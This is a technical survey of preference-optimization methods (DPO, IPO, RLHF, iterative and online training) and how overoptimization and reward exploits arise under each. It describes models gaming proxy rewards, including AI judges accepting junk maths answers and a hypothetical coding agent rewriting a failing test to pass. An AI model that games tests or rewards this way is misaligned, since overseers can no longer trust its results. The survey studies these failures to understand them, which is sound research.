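# Offline, Iterative and Online Preference Optimization: Which Reward Exploits Each Can Reach

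## The training methods and what counts as a reward exploit

Preference optimization is a stage of language-model training in which developers adjust a model towards the responses that people prefer. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good answers. It relies on comparisons, in which a person or an AI judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons in three ways. Offline methods train on a fixed set of responses and labels collected beforehand. Iterative methods train in rounds, using new responses from the latest model and new labels each time. Online methods sample responses from the model throughout training and score them as they are generated.

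All three methods can produce a model whose responses score well but are bad. The failure can be mild, such as summaries that get longer without getting better, or absurd. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how often AI judges accept junk as the answer to a maths problem, and one judge marked a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems. A model trained against such a judge can get its reward without doing any maths.

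The proxy reward is the score that training uses. It may come from a learned reward model, an AI judge or a suite of software tests. The true reward is the quality that this score stands for. Experiments usually measure it with a hidden checker that plays no part in training.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

The policy $\pi$ is the language model being trained, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the same model before preference training. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, the preferred one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$.

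To turn comparisons into scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. DPO relies on the fact that these predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

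A learned reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the dataset. This loss involves only responses that are in the dataset. Whatever number the model gives to a very different response is a guess from the patterns it picked up.

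### The KL-penalized objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then looks for a policy that earns high reward without departing too far from the reference:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

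The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become since the start of training. It is zero if the policy has not changed. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

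This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ does not move its maximum, and $r/\beta$ is the same thing as $\log e^{r/\beta}$, so the quantity to maximize becomes

$$-\sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a negative KL divergence, except that the expression under the fraction line does not sum to one. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it. That gives a proper probability distribution,

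$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and the quantity to maximize is now $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \log Z$. The second term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself.

The optimum is the reference policy with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, but a very rare one can have its probability multiplied by an enormous factor if $\beta$ is small. Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, since $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. RLHF therefore approaches it by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The classic algorithm for this is PPO (proximal policy optimization). A newer one,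 GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

### From the optimum to DPO

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, avoids both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve it for the reward. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

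The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the gap, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of human choices in terms of two language models. Now replace the unknown optimum with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$. The part of the reward that survives the cancellation is called the implicit reward:

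$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Putting it into the reward model's loss, in place of the learned reward, yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order.

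IPO (identity preference optimization), from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, swaps the logistic loss for a squared one, which pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of pushing it up without limit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

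In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when they use the same preferences. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that this holds even for preferences that do not follow Bradley-Terry, as long as the reward-fitting problem has a finite solution. The two methods can still fail in different ways, because the equivalence applies only to exact optima and requires data in which every response the policy could give has some chance of appearing. This is a requirement on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses of another policy. Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and real training runs stop well short of the optimum.

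### Where responses and labels come from

The terms "online" and "offline" conflate whether the current policy writes the responses it trains on with whether feedback on those responses arrives during training. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates these two questions. The table below follows that division but adds detail about the labels, because what the scorer learned from matters a great deal.

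| Method | Source of the responses | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | A fixed dataset, often written by other models | Choices recorded with the dataset |
| RLHF with a frozen reward model | The current policy | A model fitted to pairs collected beforehand |
| Iterative DPO | The latest policy, refreshed each round | New labels each round, from people, an AI judge or a reward model |
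| Online DPO with an AI judge | The current policy | A judge that compares each new pair |
| Online RL with a checker or environment | The current policy | A program or test suite run on each attempt |

People most often misread the second row. Guo and colleagues class the reinforcement-learning step of standard RLHF as online because it samples responses from the policy as it trains. But the reward model in that step has usually been trained only on a fixed set of pairs, the same kind of set that offline DPO uses. As the policy changes, its responses become less and less like anything in the reward model's training data. Sampling more responses produces more scores but adds no new human judgment.

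When another model wrote the dataset, the policy's distribution already differs from the dataset's at the first step, and training then widens the difference. Guo and colleagues illustrated this initial difference with two older models. GPT-2 Large gave clearly lower probability to summaries sampled from PaLM 2 S than to its own.

The regimes form a scale according to how often the model that writes the responses is refreshed. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this scale with $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes. Offline training has $s = \infty$ because the responses never change, and fully online training has $s = 1$. Iterative DPO usually makes a whole pass over the data in each round, which puts it towards the offline end. The team also tried values of 5, 10 and 100. The loss function can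 be chosen separately from $s$, and they ran DPO's loss at every point on the scale, building each pair from the policy's own samples.

Their scorers, however, stayed fixed. A ready-made reward model graded the chat responses, and a rule-based program checked the maths answers against a reference. Lowering $s$ to 1 let the policy learn from more recent samples but did not correct the scorer's mistakes. Iterative training may not correct them either, since its "new labels" can come from an old reward model rather than a new round of human comparisons.

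### Measuring overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when further training raises the proxy reward, or moves the policy further from the reference, while the true reward falls. Measuring it takes many true labels, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by having a model label the data instead of humans.

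"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treats the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The paper trains proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for testing. It then optimizes responses against each proxy and scores the results with the gold model. The policies are from the GPT-3 family, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters.

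They compared two ways of optimizing. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning, here PPO, changes the policy itself. The horizontal axis in both cases is distance from the starting policy, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which works like a budget that optimization spends. For best-of-$n$ an exact formula gives the spending, $\mathrm{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$, so that picking the best of 1,000 costs about 6 nats (the unit of KL when one uses natural logarithms). The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed two different curves:

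$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

These $\beta$s are fitted constants, unrelated to the KL penalty. In each formula, $\alpha$ gives the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. The true reward peaks where the slope is zero, at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Each method loses all its gains if $d$ keeps growing past its own peak, to twice the peak's $d$ for best-of-$n$ and about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$s, so their gold scores held up for longer.

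Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its prediction at $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and it held. Their curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the origin, where its slope is infinite, and they chose it only because the alternatives fitted worse.

KL divergence is a decent measure for comparing runs of one method but a poor one for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, though the two looked much more alike when plotted against proxy score. A small KL can also hide a large change in behavior. If the reference policy gives some exploit once in a million responses, and training raises that to one in twenty without changing the relative probabilities of the other responses, the KL divergence is only about half a nat.

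The gold reward model and the proxies were all GPT-3 models with a scoring layer, so they may share blind spots. An exploit that scores well on both the gold model and a proxy would count as a real improvement, so the design probably understates the problem. It also doesn't capture any difference between what labelers choose and what they want.

These 2022 results come from models that are now very old, but the approach has lasted. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also describes overoptimization in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. Recent experiments can do without a gold model when answers are checkable. Lyu and colleagues hid a rule-based checker from the policy and audited the checker by hand. The checker agreed with the human verdict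 on 195 of 200 responses, and all five disagreements were correct answers in the wrong format.

### Four routes to a bad response

A reward exploit is a response or course of action with high proxy reward and low true reward. A policy can come to produce one in four main ways, which need different remedies.

An inherited exploit is one that already appears in the training data or that the labels favor. The standard example is length. If annotators tend to pick the longer answer, a policy trained on their choices will learn to be long-winded without any exploration. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO amplified this bias. A reward model fitted to the same labels will learn the same bias, so moving from offline to online training does not remove it.

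Through extrapolation, the policy can also move towards a bad response that nobody scored. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives each the same probability, and the dataset has two comparisons: one annotator preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, and another preferred $y_2$ to $y_1$. Because $y_3$ does not appear in the dataset, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that splits its probability evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$ therefore has the same loss as one that gives each the same tiny probability and puts almost everything on $y_3$. Rafailov and colleagues give this example for DPO, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar one for IPO.

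The term "reward exploit" fits such a failure somewhat loosely, because no scorer made a mistake about $y_3$. Its implicit reward is high only because its probability went up.

With a live scorer, the policy can discover exploits by trial. When it samples a response that the reward model or judge overrates, the update makes that response more likely, so later batches contain more of it. The scorer's error may itself come from extrapolation. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better, which keeps rewarding length far beyond the range where that was true. This route differs from DPO's extrapolation because the policy actually samples the response and is rewarded for it.

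A model can also discover exploits by acting in an environment. A coding agent opens files, runs programs and sees the results, and its reward may depend on the state in which it leaves the machine. It could exploit this reward by rewriting a failing test so that the test passes. Such an exploit is a sequence of actions, some of which are possible only after earlier ones succeed, so a list of bad final answers would be little help in spotting it.

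### Which exploits a training run can reach

An exploit is reachable if a real training run is likely to produce and reinforce it within the run's samples and updates. This category is much narrower than the set of all exploits, and also narrower than the set an ideal optimizer would choose.

The closed-form optimum shows how wide the difference can be. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$, that one exploit has a proxy reward 2 points above every other response, and that the reference policy gives it with probability one in a million. The optimum multiplies the exploit's weight by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, relative to everything else, so the optimal policy would produce it more than 99% of the time. A training run of the size that Lyu and colleagues used samples 76,800 responses (300 steps with 256 responses each). At the starting rate, the exploit would appear 0.08 times per run on average.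 In more than nine runs out of ten it would never appear, and the policy would get no reward for it.

Training reinforces a sampled exploit only if the scorer accepts it and its reward stands out from those of other responses. GRPO reinforces a response only if its reward is above its group's average, so an exploit gets no reinforcement on a prompt where every honest answer already gets full marks.

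Lyu and colleagues put the first two conditions into one number. Propensity is how often the starting policy produces a given exploit, and exposure is propensity times the rate at which the proxy accepts it. Multiplied by the number of responses per step, exposure gives the rewarded exploits to expect at each step:

$$\text{expected rewarded exploits per step} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{acceptance rate}$$

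They looked for 14 known families of junk answer, including lone symbols, gibberish and bare claims to be correct. Their starting policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step, or about 8 in a whole run. Consistent with this, the runs that started from a policy without added exploits showed no exploitation in 300 steps, although some of the judges were very easy to fool. Exploitation appeared only after the team added junk answers to the policy's fine-tuning data. In the main runs, each pattern that took hold had already received between 234 and 804 rewards.

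A vulnerable judge can therefore look safe throughout an experiment because the policy never produced the right string. Training at a larger scale may still expose the weakness. A one-in-a-million response appears about ten times in ten million samples, and it can become more common during training, since all responses share the same network and rewarding one can make similar ones likelier. The count of 19 also covers only the exploit families that the detectors could recognize, in a single small model. A more capable policy may start out more likely to produce these exploits, or may find others.

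Offline training has no sampling step, so which exploits it can reach depends only on the data and the updates. It can reach an inherited exploit because the dataset contains it. Extrapolation can reach responses that the starting policy would almost never have sampled, because the DPO loss doesn't directly limit where the probability taken from rejected responses goes.

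## How DPO overoptimizes without sampling anything new

DPO overoptimizes even though it never samples from the policy during training, and so cannot come across new responses that a reward model overrates. The main evidence is the 2024 scaling-laws study by Rafailov and colleagues, which trained policies with three offline losses on one summarization task and measured how far each policy moved from its starting point and how good its summaries were.

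### Quality peaks early and then falls

The team trained Pythia models, an older open family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with about 92,000 pairs of summaries. After supervised fine-tuning on TL;DR, each model had one epoch (a single pass over the pairs) of preference training with DPO, IPO or SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), at seven values of $\beta$. All three losses act on the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected summary. DPO keeps widening the gap, but less strongly as it grows. IPO moves the gap towards a fixed target from either side. SLiC widens it only until it reaches a set margin.

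A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further. An implicit-reward gap of 1 requires the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 10 when $\beta = 0.1$, and by 100 when $\beta = 0.01$.

As a proxy for the true reward, GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts, and the policy's win rate measured its quality. With 256 posts, the win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so individual points on these curves are weak evidence, and conclusions have to rest on the pattern across many runs.

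The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew. At the loosest settings, most runs did best at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through the epoch, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. With 128 pairs per update, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates. No comparison had come up twice by then, so the models cannot have declined because they were memorizing repeated examples.

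The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference and began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO did better than the other two losses. It stayed closer to the reference at the same $\beta$, and with the 6.9-billion-parameter model it showed little or no decline. SLiC did about as badly as DPO, even though it also stops widening the margin between preferred and rejected responses once the margin reaches a target. This suggests that IPO's penalty for overshooting the target matters more than having a target.

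Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits these results when the win rate replaces the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the form they had found for best-of-$n$ sampling. The fit therefore shows that the win rate also peaks and then declines in offline training, but it is weak evidence for any particular formula.

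Rafailov and colleagues saw the same hump with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, so it is not limited to Pythia or TL;DR. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, later tested a stronger model and trained it for longer. They ran DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the TL;DR pairs and had GPT-4 compare the result with the starting model. The DPO model won 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, so by the end of the second epoch it was already worse than the starting model.

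### Training metrics do not show the decline

Fit to held-out preferences is a poor guide to when the win rate peaks. The usual measure of fit is implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between this accuracy and the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it vanished among models of the same size. The training loss was no more informative.

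Part of the reason is that the accuracy, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, compares ratios to the reference policy and ignores the raw probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 4%, and training lowers these to 0.2% and 0.4%. The preferred response has kept a fifth of its probability and the rejected one only a tenth, so the pair counts as correct. Yet the policy is still twice as likely to generate the rejected response as the preferred one, and 99.4% of the time it generates something else. The win rate depends on what the policy generates, which the accuracy on the dataset's two responses doesn't measure.

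### The loss leaves most of the policy undetermined

For each pair, the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the gap between the two implicit rewards:

$$\Delta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

If both probabilities halve, each implicit reward drops by $\beta \log 2$ and $\Delta$ doesn't change. The same is true if both are multiplied by any other common factor. But probabilities must sum to one, so the probability removed from these two responses goes to other responses, and the loss has no term for those.

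Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe this as one equation with two unknowns. In their example, the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, and the loss is lowest when the trained policy makes the preferred response 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet this condition, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005.

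Rafailov and colleagues state the general case in linear algebra. Let $v$ be the list of log-ratios $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, with one entry for every possible response to every prompt. Comparison $i$ becomes a vector $q_i$ with $+1$ at the preferred response, $-1$ at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^\top v\big)$$

where the choice of $g$ gives DPO, IPO or SLiC. Any change $u$ to the log-ratios with $q_i^\top u = 0$ for every comparison leaves the loss exactly as it was. Such changes form the null space of the matrix whose rows are the $q_i$. For TL;DR this matrix has about 92,000 rows, while a single prompt has some $10^{235}$ possible responses of 50 tokens if the vocabulary has 50,000 entries. Nearly every direction in which the policy could move is one that the data say nothing about.

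From this they prove that the loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on unseen responses, provided two conditions hold. Some change that preserves the loss must involve only responses in the dataset, and every prompt must have at least one response outside it. The proof starts from one minimum, lowers the probabilities of some dataset responses without changing the loss, and moves the freed probability to an unseen response. Both conditions are easy to meet. Lowering the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor satisfies the first, and the second holds because no dataset contains every response.

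The proposition also presupposes that a minimum exists. With a single consistent label, DPO has none, because the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows. Disagreement between annotators supplies one, which is why the earlier example with three equally likely responses had contradictory labels for $y_1$ and $y_2$ and none for $y_3$. Its two comparisons contribute

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

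which is lowest at $\Delta = 0$, where it equals $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$. Every policy that treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ alike reaches this value.

| Probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | DPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 1.39 | 0.99 |
| 0, 0, 1 (as a limit) | 1.39 | 1.10 |

The last row is a limit because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but a policy can get arbitrarily close to it without raising the loss.

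As the right-hand column shows, an explicit KL penalty would distinguish these four policies and favor the first. DPO is derived from an objective with this penalty, but the penalty carries over in full only when the data cover every response. Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, in which the penalty applies only to responses in the dataset, so moving probability to unseen responses incurs no penalty. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as those in the dataset, every optimum of this second objective cuts each dataset response, including the preferred one, to at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability. This condition is likely to hold when the dataset has two responses per prompt.

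Guo, Li and Chen (2025) reach a similar diagnosis in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* by splitting the DPO loss into two parts. One part uses the preference labels, and the other keeps the policy near the reference. The second part needs no labels, but standard DPO computes it only on the labeled responses. They prove that if this second part covered every response, an optimal policy would scale the probabilities of all unseen responses by the same factor relative to the reference, so none of them could become much more likely while the others did not.

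The penalty also fails in the opposite direction, by letting the policy move where it should stay. At the reference policy, $\Delta$ is zero regardless of the data, and for almost any set of preferences the loss falls as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that this forces a trade-off for a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Under mild assumptions, a policy that improves on prompts where the reference was poor must get worse on prompts where the reference was already optimal.

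### A test small enough to count every response

A real language model has too many possible responses to list them all and see which ones gained probability. Rafailov and colleagues therefore built a toy problem with only 27 possible sequences. A small recurrent network chooses among three actions three times in a row, like a language model writing a three-token response from a three-token vocabulary. The researchers first fine-tuned the network on three example sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them.

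At $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability onto a few sequences that appeared in neither stage of training, and the probability of the two compared sequences tended to fall. Repeated DPO runs with the same data and settings gave noticeably different results, and in some the preferred sequence kept much of its probability. A loss with many equally good solutions would produce this variation.

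The test deliberately uses very little data, with only one preference for 27 sequences, and a recurrent network this small may generalize very differently from a pretrained model. Still, the test shows that ordinary gradient descent can find the unwanted solutions.

The same study gives a second, untested explanation for why small values of $\beta$ do worse. If we read a language model's scores for the next token as estimates of the reward still to come, the value of a half-written response is a soft maximum over every possible next token, including those that never follow in the data. As $\beta$ shrinks, the soft maximum approaches a true maximum, so a single overestimated token can set the value of everything before it. Overestimation of this kind is a well-known problem in offline reinforcement learning.

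### Why preferred responses become less likely

The most visible symptom is that preferred responses lose probability during training meant to favor them. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss decreases. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on held-out pairs. The fall also tends to persist. In the Llama-3 runs by Pipano and colleagues, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three.

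Some of this fall is simple bookkeeping. Developers often begin by fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses, so those responses look much like samples from it. For samples from the reference, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

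which can never be positive. Any movement away from the reference, good or bad, makes its typical responses less likely on average. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this fall and got the hump again: quality improved at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and dropped only after they had fallen a long way. A policy that refused to give up any of this probability could not have improved.

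The rest comes from how a network's parameters tie responses together. Lowering the rejected response also lowers whatever resembles it, and the preferred response often does. Razin and colleagues analyzed the simplest case, one prompt with single-token answers. A language model keeps a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$ and scores the token by how well that vector matches its internal state. During training, the log-probability of a third token $z$ changes in proportion to

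$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle$$

plus a term that is the same for every such token. Here $y^+$ is the preferred token and $y^-$ the rejected one. If the two mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the direction that remains may have little to do with either.

When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The size of the fall is a poor measure of the harm. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Training the same model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" caused a smaller fall, from 0.98 to 0.39, but "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability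 goes to equally good responses and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

A catastrophic case also occurred with full-length responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model marked refusals as preferred. The model already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, and training mostly taught it to prefer one refusal to another. DPO cut its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusals fell even though every pair containing a refusal and a compliant answer favored the refusal, and no part of the training rewarded helpfulness.

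To test whether similarity was the cause, the team scored each pair by the similarity of the model's internal vectors for its two responses. The score is $\langle h^+, h^- \rangle - \|h^+\|^2$, where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the sums of those vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. They then trained models on sets of 512 ordinary chat pairs, each from a different part of the score ranking. Models trained on higher-scoring sets lost more probability on the preferred responses, in exact order of score, while those trained on the lowest-scoring sets gained probability. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the collapse. This is good evidence that pairs of similar responses drive displacement in these models, though all the models date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters.

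### Where the probability goes

According to the null-space argument, the loss does not determine where the lost probability goes, so something else in the training process must. Two candidates are token geometry and the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities.

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and training pushes down the third. The gradient lowers that token's score by 0.98 and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, by 0.9 for the first and 0.08 for the second. After one step of that size, the probabilities are about 96%, 3.8% and 0.3%. The second token has lost more than half its probability, although the update targeted only the third, and the first has gained everything the other two lost. If the preferred response includes the second token, it becomes less likely along with the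 rejected one. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) calls this the squeezing effect and uses it to explain why long DPO runs make even desired outputs less likely.

The measured effect can be large. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M with DPO for several epochs on Anthropic's dialogue data. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.9, making them roughly 150,000 times less likely. Rejected responses fell by 26.35 and unrelated ones by even more, 27.55, while the model's most likely outputs gained 5.85. With IPO, preferred responses fell by only 0.95 and unrelated ones by 7.82, in line with the milder overoptimization that Rafailov and colleagues had seen. DPO produced the wider gap between preferred and rejected responses, 14.45 against 8.48 for IPO, so anyone choosing by the gap alone would have picked the more damaged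 policy.

Squeezing should be worst when the rejected response was already unlikely, as it often is when another model wrote the dataset. That would favor training on the policy's own responses. The refusal experiment doesn't fit this view well, because the pairs that caused displacement came from the model itself, while DPO on pairs written by other models and labeled by people caused none. In that experiment, the similarity between the two responses seems to have mattered more than who wrote them.

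The two mechanisms can also act together. A model that refuses three quarters of unsafe requests complies with the rest, so compliance was already fairly likely and could gain the probability that refusals lost.

Whether displacement does harm depends a lot on the task. A Reddit post has many decent summaries, so probability that leaves one can land on another, whereas a maths problem has few correct solutions, so the probability is more likely to land on a wrong one. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several studies have found DPO tends to degrade maths and reasoning, and displacement may be part of the reason.

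Keeping preferred responses from becoming less likely doesn't remove the whole problem. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) examined a variant of DPO with an added supervised term that rewards the model for reproducing preferred responses. The implicit reward of those responses stayed between −0.072 and +0.052 while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2, so almost the entire gap between the two came from making rejected responses less likely. The model still lost ability on some tasks, and the paper does not establish why.

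### In what sense this is reward hacking

Guo, Li and Chen describe DPO's failure as a reward-hacking effect without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues are more guarded, saying that reward hacking is not well defined for methods like DPO. As in overoptimization, the policy keeps moving away from the reference while the quality of its responses falls, but the cause is different.

If a frozen reward model has an exploit, it exists before policy training begins, and anyone who submitted the right response would see the inflated score. DPO starts with no such exploits because the policy equals the reference at the first step, so every log-ratio is zero and every response has an implicit reward of zero. An unseen response can therefore get a high implicit reward only after training has raised its probability, so the high reward can't be what caused the increase.

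The preference data lack information about the responses that are gaining probability. There is no faulty judge for a developer to repair, and correcting wrong labels on existing pairs would not help much, because even a correctly labeled pair constrains only the gap between its two responses.

In practice, this failure is hard to separate from inherited exploits. Because a network generalizes, an unseen response can also gain probability by sharing a feature, such as length, with responses that annotators preferred, and then the cause does lie in the labels. But length cannot explain the whole decline. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the hump remained and may even have got worse.

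## Exploits inherited from the preference dataset

A policy can also learn bad behavior because the labels favor it. Sometimes annotators share a preference, such as for long answers or bold text, that has little to do with quality. A poor response may also have won the only comparison it appeared in by chance. Collecting more labels averages out these chance errors, but the new labels will still reflect the shared preference.

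### From a mild preference to a habit

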